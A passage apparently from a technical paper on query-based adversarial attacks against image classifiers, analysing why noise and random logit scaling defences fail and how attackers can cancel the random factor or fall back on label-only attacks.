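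In the linear model, adding noise to the submitted image protects much less than adding it to the scores. If each colour value receives independent noise with standard deviation t, the margin receives noise with standard deviation t‖g‖. The last factor in the first formula becomes 1 + t²/b², so noise as large as the attacker's own changes (t = b) only doubles the number of queries. Duchi and colleagues observed the same effect for linear samples.

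*Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number. This leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy. However, an attacker can remove the random factor if the classifier returns probabilities for at least three labels. The differences between the logarithms of the probabilities equal the differences between the scaled logits, and dividing one difference by another cancels the factor. The ratio still changes sign at the decision boundary. A test of such a defence therefore has to include attackers who know how it works.

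Curvature makes independent noise more harmful than these formulas suggest. The random-sign attack uses probes of length b√d, which is the best way to overcome noise on a linear function. If the scores are linear only over a fixed distance, the probes can't get longer as the image grows, and the noise term gains a factor of d even under a per-pixel limit. If the perturbation's total length is also fixed, the conditions are close to those of the general theory. The relevant result is then Loginov and colleagues' finding that smoothness cannot reduce the d² factor to a lower power of d, although it concerns strongly convex functions and near-optimal points.

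A defender could also distort the scores in a fixed way, so that repeating a query gives no new information. For λ-strongly convex functions, Loginov and colleagues proved that a distortion with slope at most M can leave an error of order M²/λ, however many queries the method makes. An attacker who only needs a wrong label may succeed despite this error.

The attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels. According to *Random Logit Scaling*, label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens. A defence that changes the scores but not the labels can't force an attacker to use more queries than the best label-only attack needs.
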